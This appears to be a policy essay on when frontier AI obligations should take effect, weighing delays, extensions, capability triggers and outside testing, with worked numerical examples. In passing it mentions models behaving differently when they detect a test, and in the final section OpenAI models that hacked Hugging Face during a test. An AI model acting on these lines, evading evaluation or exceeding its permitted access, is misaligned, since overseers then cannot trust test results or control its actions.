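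Some dangers also have thresholds. Suppose a model can help with a certain cyberattack only once it can do tasks that take an expert 200 hours. If the horizon grows from 40 hours to 640 during a delay, the danger appears partway through. If the threshold is 2,000 hours, the same growth doesn't reach it, and if it is 20 hours, the danger existed before the delay began.

Danger can even grow faster than measured capability when an attack has many steps. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps half the time completes the whole sequence about once in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, it completes the sequence about once in nine attempts, or roughly 110 times as often. Safeguards and defences reduce the danger. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the people who run the target system can use AI to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

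So the doubling calculation shows how different the models may be by the time a rule applies, and therefore how much less useful an initial estimate of the danger may be by then. It doesn't measure how much danger a postponement adds.

### Delaying training and delaying a rule

Developers can also delay their own work. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as a voluntary step alongside proposals for legislation. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

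Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic is pausing one training run while its research continues. When the run starts, the company can presumably use what its researchers have learned since the pause began.

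*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival without making much difference to when anyone builds a dangerous model.

In the same forecasts, restricting the use of new models for AI research has more effect. If companies waited 14 days before using each new model to develop the next one, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than the wait because the wait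 applies to every new generation, but the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model. All these figures depend on one uncertain model of how AI research speeds itself up.

Delaying a model's training improves safety by giving regulators and safety researchers more time before the model exists, but postponing a rule reduces safety because developers keep improving their models while the duty is on hold. A company's pause is therefore a poor substitute for a rule that starts on time. If the AI Futures Project is right, a six-week pause in pretraining would make up for only a few days of a 16-month postponement.

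### Where delay costs more than in banking

Rules for AI go out of date faster than financial rules. The $75 million threshold for the auditor's check dates from the early 2000s, and adjusting it for the growth of the stock market since 2005 would multiply it by about 5.5. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows that much in 17 months. A computing-power threshold that covers only the most powerful models when legislators choose it may cover many ordinary ones by the compliance date. It may also miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power.

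Tests go out of date too. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If a law had relied on those tasks and taken effect two years later, regulators would have been enforcing it with a test that could no longer tell the strongest models apart. Capital ratios don't have this problem, because supervisors can calculate them the same way however much capital a bank has.

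A bank that complies late can still raise capital to cover loans it made years earlier, and those loans are then as well protected as if the rule had started on time. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. Thieves may also copy weights that a company meant to keep private, and preventing such theft was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its training run. A duty to test models before release does nothing about a dangerous model that is already on thousands of computers.

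Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 16-month delay is longer than their lead. By the time a postponed duty starts in the US, companies abroad may have models as capable as the ones legislators were worried about when they passed the law. A security duty that started on time could make it harder for foreign companies to catch up by stealing model weights, though it wouldn't stop them from doing their own research.

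Banking crises do lasting damage, but governments have recovered from them by rescuing banks and writing new rules. It is less clear that people could recover from an engineered pandemic or from losing control of a very capable AI system. The usual economic argument for waiting, which Parisi, Fon and Ghei make, is that delay is valuable because a law is hard to undo. When the harm the law would prevent is also hard to undo, acting early has the same kind of value, since it keeps more choices open.

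New AI regulators also know less about the companies they supervise than bank supervisors did before Basel III. A delay would give the EU's small AI Office time to hire, but in the meantime the office would learn little from developers beyond what they volunteered.

When access is voluntary, a company can limit what evidence outsiders publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could have seen it without publishing it.

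### Where delay costs less than in banking

Few companies build frontier models, so officials can quickly find out which ones are prepared and press the others, even before a duty is binding. That was much harder with the payment checks, which depended on merchants and banks across Europe. But when one of these few developers refuses to cooperate, as Meta did when it declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, it leaves a large gap in coverage.

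Most leading developers already have safety frameworks, written company policies that set out which capabilities would be dangerous and what precautions the company will take when a model has them. The public therefore has some protection during a delay. Similarly, many banks held more capital than the law required while Basel III was phasing in.

A company decides for itself whether it has reached one of its thresholds, whereas a bank's supervisor sets the formula for its capital ratio and can check the result. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In a November 2026 securities filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating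 AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra had not seen the evidence that Anthropic removed, much of which METR said was open to more than one interpretation.

Some leading developers also want regulation. In an essay, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for a slowdown. In finance, by contrast, small American companies opposed the auditor's check from the start, and no large group of banks campaigned for higher capital requirements.

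Support of this kind should make a postponement less damaging, because a company that wants a rule is likely to prepare for it and then defend the compliance date. But a company can support regulation in general and still lobby over the details, and it will tend to prefer duties that match what it already does. Developers that object to a rule are also the least likely to meet it voluntarily, so a delay matters most in their case.

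Because of these differences, delaying some duties does more harm than delaying others. Safety frameworks and cooperation from companies can partly replace a duty to assess risks while it is on hold. They are a weaker replacement for duties meant to let outsiders check what a company reports.

### When waiting for better knowledge pays

The best argument for delay is that legislators will know more later. Researchers still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities and how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A law that requires the wrong testing method could waste developers' time and give the public false confidence. Waiting a year or two might produce a much better rule.

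Whether a delay is worth the risk depends on how much better the rule becomes and how fast the danger grows. Suppose a rule adopted now would prevent 50% of the expected harm, while a rule adopted in 16 months would prevent 80%. Without a rule, the expected harm is 10 units in the first 16 months. In the next 16 months, it is 10 units if the danger stays constant, or 40 if the danger doubles every eight months. The table shows how much harm each choice prevents.

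| Choice | Steady danger | Growing danger |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and never revise the rule | 10 | 25 |
| Wait 16 months for the better rule | 8 | 32 |
| Start now and switch to the better rule after 16 months | 13 | 37 |

Waiting for a better rule can be better than starting early, even when danger grows quickly. If the early rule can never change, waiting is worse when the danger is steady but better when it grows, because most of the harm comes in the second period, when the better rule would apply. People who expect very rapid progress therefore have a reason to care about a rule's quality as well as its start date.

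Starting early and revising is best in both cases, so the case for waiting depends on the early rule getting in the way of the later one. This could happen if companies that have paid for one system resist switching to another, or if politicians feel that they have already dealt with the problem. An early start is worse than waiting only if it lowers the later rule's effectiveness from 80% to below 67.5% when danger is growing, or to below 30% when danger is steady.

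Waiting also depends on the better rule arriving on time. In the growing-danger case, that rule needs at least a 78% chance of arriving as planned for waiting to beat even an early rule that nobody ever revises. The three financial rules that officials reopened early are too little evidence to estimate this probability for AI, but they are a reason to doubt that it is as high as 78%.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for starting early. If damage from the first 16 months lasts into later years, it should count for more than 10. Once it counts 2.4 times as much, an early rule that never changes does as well as waiting, even though the danger is growing.

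For a delay to be worthwhile, legislators would also have to learn something by waiting, but some knowledge only comes from applying a rule. The cheaper standard for the auditor's check, for example, came after large companies had experience with the first one. Delay can also hold back the services that firms need to comply, as it did with price data for the EU's trading rules. The same could happen with AI if testing firms don't hire staff or develop methods until the law creates customers for them.

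Waiting is therefore likely to help most with detailed technical requirements, such as which test a model must pass, when researchers are close to agreeing on a method and a bad choice would be hard to reverse. It helps least with duties to report incidents or give outside evaluators access, because regulators need little new research to write those duties and the resulting information would help them decide what else to require.

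## Ways to time frontier AI obligations

Legislators can set different start dates for different duties, such as reporting incidents and passing a particular test. They can also choose which companies comply first, what happens if standards are late, and whether a duty starts on a calendar date or when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The calculations below assume that capability doubles every four months, which is close to METR's latest figure for software tasks but may be too fast for other work.

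### Dates with a limit on delay

A law can set a compliance date and cap how long a regulator may postpone it in total. The Volcker Rule and the EU's trading rules both did this, and officials used the full delay each time. Legislators should therefore judge such a law by its latest possible compliance date. At one doubling every four months, three one-year extensions, as in the Volcker Rule, would allow 512-fold growth, while three one-month extensions would allow 68% growth.

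A cap on extensions doesn't bind the legislature. New York changed its frontier law before any developer had to comply, and the EU passed its pause on sustainability reporting in 47 days. But with a cap, developers who want more time have to persuade a majority of legislators instead of one regulator. If the extensions last only a month, developers also have little time to persuade them.

Regulators can also make each company earn its extension by meeting published milestones, much as the EBA required migration plans for online payment checks. A developer might have to sign an agreement with a testing organisation by March and give it trial access to an existing model by May. In the simple model of preparation above, a company prepares early only if it gives the date at least a 62.5% chance of holding. If missing the milestones costs the company 5, whether or not legislators later drop the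 rule, waiting costs 16 × *p* + 5 on average, so the company prepares as long as *p* is above 31%.

Companies can meet milestones without being ready to comply. Most online card payments, for example, still broke the authentication rule after most cards and merchants had the technology. A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing milestones that require an outsider to take part, such as a completed trial test. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator could check on each of them every month.

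### Which companies, models and duties come first

Several bills treat large developers differently from smaller ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July. Under the act, a developer's duties would depend on its size and could include independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments. Legislators could use similar tiers to decide when each developer must start complying.

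Giving smaller firms more time worked for the margin rules, where they could copy the systems that large firms had built. But in AI, smaller companies may catch up during their extra time. If a developer is nine months behind the leaders and gets an extra 12 months, then for the last three of those months its duties won't have begun, even though its models will be more capable than the leaders' models were when the leaders' duties began.

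Legislators might later exempt companies whose obligations haven't started yet, as they did with the auditor's check. That would be harder to justify for AI, because a small developer's model can do as much damage as an equally capable model from a large one. It would be safer to apply the obligations to later developers when their models reach a set level of capability, whatever the size of the company.

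A law can also cover new models immediately and give developers more time for existing ones, as the EU's AI Act does. After a year, a model released just before the cutoff would have about an eighth of the measured capability of the newest models. It could still be dangerous, particularly if people can download it and add tools or further training. Legislators could apply the cheapest duties, such as incident reporting, to existing models from the start and set a deadline for the other duties.

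Exempting models released before a cutoff date would give developers a reason to release models early, unless the date fell before the law's adoption, as it did for illiquid funds under the Volcker Rule. Developers might also call a new model an update of an exempt one. A regulator could respond by treating an update as a new model if it scores much higher than the exempt version on the same tests.

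Another option is to start with reporting and add outside audits later. California, New York and Illinois have taken the first step with frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The reports could help auditors decide what to examine, and a six-month gap would allow time to train the auditors, although AI capability would grow 2.8-fold in that time.

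Legislators might also drop the more expensive duty before it starts, as Congress did with the auditor's check for small companies. They should put both stages and both dates in the same law, because a second law requiring audits could take a long time to pass. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow to act.

### When standards are late

A law can also start a duty once standards are ready. The EU rejected this condition for the AI Act's high-risk duties, and it would be even harder to use for frontier AI because tests become outdated quickly. If officials waited for a test that would stay reliable for several years, they might never start the duty.

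A default duty is a compromise between waiting for standards and starting without them. If the standard isn't ready by the compliance date, developers follow a simpler rule until it is. For example, the regulator could choose qualified testers and let them use their own methods. Similarly, banks without approval to use their own risk models must use the standard formulas.

Companies that help write a standard also have a reason to finish it quickly if the default is demanding, and a reason to stall if the default is easier than the standard.

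A default could make developers pay for a temporary system and then for a permanent one. Suppose the default costs 6, the permanent standard costs 10, and work worth 4 carries over. A developer that does both spends 12 instead of 10. Legislators can keep this extra cost low by choosing a default that developers can mostly reuse, such as secure access for testers and good records, rather than one that requires a specific test.

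*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper for the Institute for Law and AI, proposes another kind of readiness condition, an "automatability trigger". A rule would take effect only once AI can do the compliance work well enough at a low enough price. The paper argues that AI will soon do many compliance tasks cheaply, including safety tests, transparency reports and incident monitoring.

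They give a sample clause in Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* for an imaginary law restricting exports of models with certain risky abilities. It would start a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system meets these conditions:

- It can tell whether the law covers a model, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives.
- Every company subject to the law can use it on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model.
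- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

Even a system this accurate would need the human check. Suppose it examines 1,000 models and the law should cover five of them. It would probably flag those five and wrongly flag about ten others.

The two authors generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a possible bargain. Supporters of a rule agree to wait, opponents commit to it in advance, and neither side has to guess how fast AI will progress. The price limit also protects small companies. The authors expect the rule to take effect in time because AI systems that can't automate compliance are probably less dangerous than those that can, at least for dangers that grow with general ability.

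The proposal acknowledges that some dangers may come before the obligation takes effect. For example, a model might help with cyberattacks well before any system can reliably detect that ability for $10,000. The sample clause also sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision, so an administration that dislikes the rule could stall it by not deciding. A decision deadline and a latest start date would make that harder.

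Firms may develop compliance tools only once companies need them, as happened with price data for the EU's trading rules, so the trigger could delay the tools it depends on. General progress in AI should reduce this problem. The paper also suggests public incentives, such as promising in advance to buy successful tools. But the trigger suits paperwork and routine testing much better than duties that rely on human testers or require developers to wait.

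### Triggers based on models

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what a developer must do if its model gains a certain ability. For example, if a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer must secure the model's weights against theft before using it further. Companies' safety frameworks already contain such commitments. A capability trigger puts a similar condition in law.

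In a related proposal on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people, to be raised only as developers prove their safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the leaders' essay names no government role and no means of enforcement. A company could therefore decide for itself whether it had proved its safeguards.

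Limits on bank dividends already tighten automatically as a bank's capital falls. But if AI obligations depended on a capability threshold, developers would have reasons to stay below it, or appear to, much as some small American companies kept their public float under $75 million.

Computing power is easier to measure than capability. Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate how many operations it will need, so a computing-power trigger gives everyone early notice. But the link between computing power and danger changes as developers learn to train models more efficiently. A capability trigger follows the danger more closely, though a developer may not know that a model has crossed the threshold until after training.

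When AI capabilities grow fast, developers have little time to prepare after a warning. Suppose a duty starts when models can do tasks that take people 80 hours, and developers need six months to prepare. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, the warning must come when models can do tasks of about 28 hours. If it doubles every three months, the warning must come at 20 hours. Legislators could set two thresholds, a lower one that starts preparation and a higher one that starts the full duty.

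A capability trigger also gives a lot of influence to whoever measures the model. Developers know their models best, but they can choose easier tests or give a model fewer attempts. Outside testers would be more independent, but they need access to the model. A law could give developers a reason to grant that access early by treating a model as above the threshold unless an outside test shows otherwise, although this would create extra work for the developers of some harmless models.

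### Reviews that can tighten a rule

In The Regulatory Review, Schrepel argues that laws should require data collection on their own effects and set thresholds for revision. Examples of what to measure include the number of reported incidents and small companies' compliance costs. High costs would suggest loosening a rule, while many incidents would usually suggest tightening it. But better reporting can raise incident counts even when AI is becoming safer.

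The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that favours holding back on AI rules while governments learn more, recommends periodic reviews and sunset clauses. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This protects companies from outdated rules, but it also means that political deadlock ends a rule instead of leaving it in force unchanged. If legislators have a 30% chance of failing to agree at each review, a rule that needs renewal has a 34% chance of surviving three reviews.

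Reviews of financial rules have loosened them more often than tightened them, as with the Basel liquidity rule and the EU's trading rules. SEC staff recommended keeping the auditor's check for mid-sized companies, but none of these reviews made a rule substantially stricter. Firms have more money and information than the people a rule protects, so a formally neutral review may still favour firms.

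Legislators could offset this by including a stricter version in the original law. For example, if developers report more than a set number of serious incidents in a year, the testing period before release might double from 30 days to 60 unless legislators vote against the change within three months. The EU's delegated acts already take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Developers might respond by reporting fewer incidents, so this design needs outside access or strong protection for whistleblowers.

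### Amodei's outline and its critics

Amodei proposed five principles for a frontier AI law in November 2026:

1. Developers would assess risks each time they start training or internally using a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees.
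4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle is a legal version of an if-then commitment. The fourth is a delay that applies again to each new generation, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding. Lifland estimates that if the delay began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

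Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents this gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. A law would reduce that pressure by making the competitors it covers wait too.

The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could therefore avoid it by making ten improvements of 10% each and arguing that none was significant, even though together they would make the model 2.6 times as capable. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the full wait.

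In September, Amodei suggested slowing frontier AI development with either capability thresholds or limits on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Lifland prefers computing-power limits and expects disputes over which models are too risky, because risk assessment is immature. Officials could probably apply computing-power limits sooner, since they wouldn't need to measure a model's danger, but the limits would also slow companies with good safeguards.

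David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Sacks argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but companies making many small, customised models can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million test would cost 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $50 million.

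The proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). A business that customises a weak model would have no new duties, but a start-up that wanted to catch up with the leaders would have them, and those leaders may help design the tests.

VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and modify them. Exempting small developers would leave some of those models uncovered, so the two replies are hard to combine. A trigger based on model capability fits the problem better than one based on company size, and public funding for tests could help the few small developers it covers.

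### Proposals to pause AI or drop the rules

Lifland doubts that better timing of safety rules would be enough. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about an international slowdown. If talks failed, the project would have development resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models.

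Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement over a pause depends on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks this will take many years, so rules that gain only a few months can't solve the problem. Even during a pause, governments would need outside access to check that companies had stopped, so supporters of a pause also have reason to want access duties to begin early.

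Sacks would rely on existing responsibilities instead of new rules. He says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears of harm are "becoming a panic". He prefers product liability to government approval. Under product liability, companies may have to pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict European liability rules start on December 9, 2026.

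Liability can cover a new danger early because courts don't have to agree on a technical standard first, and a company can't be sure that a harmful product will escape it. But victims can sue only after the harm, and they must usually show what caused it. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

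Amodei wants AI companies to face both regulation and legal liability. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from being sued. Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas.

Some members of Congress have proposed overriding state laws instead. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft combined an override with a duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The effect of an override depends on what replaces the state laws. If a three-year override removed a frontier duty without replacing it, it would work like a three-year postponement, long enough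 for nine doublings.

### An example: outside testing before release

Suppose Congress adopts a law in January 2027 that requires developers to give outside testers 30 days with each leading model before release. Legislators are considering three designs:

- A 24-month transition: every developer must comply from January 2029.
- The largest first: five leading developers must comply from July 2027, and everyone else from January 2029.
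- A capability trigger: the duty covers any developer's model with a time horizon of at least 160 hours, or about four working weeks.

Each of the five leaders releases a model every April and October. A sixth developer does the same but is nine months behind. The leaders' horizon is 40 hours in January 2027 and doubles every four months. The table covers releases in 2027 and 2028.

| | 24-month transition | Largest first | Capability trigger |
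|---|---|---|---|
| When the leaders' models are first covered | January 2029 | July 2027 | September 2027 |
| Leaders' releases without the required test | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| When the sixth developer's models are first covered | January 2029 | January 2029 | June 2028 |
| Sixth developer's releases without the required test | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Longest horizon of a model released without the test | About 1,520 hours | 320 hours | 113 hours |

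The capability trigger does best on the last measure because it covers the sixth developer as soon as its models become capable enough. It also adjusts if progress slows. With a seven-month doubling time, the leaders would reach a 160-hour horizon in March 2028 instead of September 2027. The trigger would miss ten of their releases, but the strongest of those would have a horizon of only about 98 hours.

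These results assume that testers measure horizons accurately. If they underestimated every horizon by half, the trigger would come four months late and miss the leaders' October 2027 models, which would have horizons of about 190 hours. An error of that size is plausible, given how uncertain METR's estimates have been for the most capable models.

The designs also differ in how strongly they encourage companies to prepare early. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25% chance each year that Congress or a court will block the law. The developer would then see a 56% chance that the January 2029 date holds, below the 62.5% it needs to prepare early. The July 2027 date would have an 87% chance, so a leading developer would start work soon after adoption. A trigger that the company expects to reach in eight months would have an 83% chance of taking effect, which is also enough for it to prepare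 early unless it thinks it can keep its measured score below 160 hours.

Under the 24-month transition, developers could release their best models in late 2028, before the duty starts. They would also have two years to lobby for a narrower law, and a presidential election would come two months before the start date. A new president couldn't cancel the statutory duty but could postpone any supporting agency rules that had not yet taken effect. Companies that waited for the election result would have little time to prepare.

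The six-month start leaves less time for lobbying, but the government might not have approved enough testers by July. If the law let the regulator choose experienced testers in that case, the shortage would not be a reason to postpone. A large developer could try to release a model through a small partner. The law could prevent this by covering any model that a large developer trained and by measuring size across the whole company group, as the margin rules do.

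If obligations begin when a model reaches a set level of capability, a developer could avoid triggering them by withholding the tools the model needs for long tasks, or by splitting its abilities between several specialised models. The model might also perform differently if it detects a test. Officials could postpone the obligations without changing the law if they refused to decide that a model had crossed the threshold. To prevent this, the law could require a decision within 30 days and treat the model as covered if officials missed the deadline.

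Legislators could combine the second and third designs. The five leaders would start in July 2027, other developers when their models reached a 160-hour horizon, and any remaining developers in January 2029. In this example, the strongest model to avoid the test would again have a horizon of 113 hours, but the leaders' start date would no longer depend on a disputed measurement.

Even the combined design has a gap, because it requires testing only before release. A developer could put off testing by offering a long "preview" to selected customers, but the law can prevent this by counting any outside access as a release. Internal use is a bigger problem, because a duty tied to release could have been in force for years without applying to the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face during a test. To cover such cases, legislators would have to require access for outside testers from the time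 a company first runs a model internally, as Amodei proposes for risk assessments.
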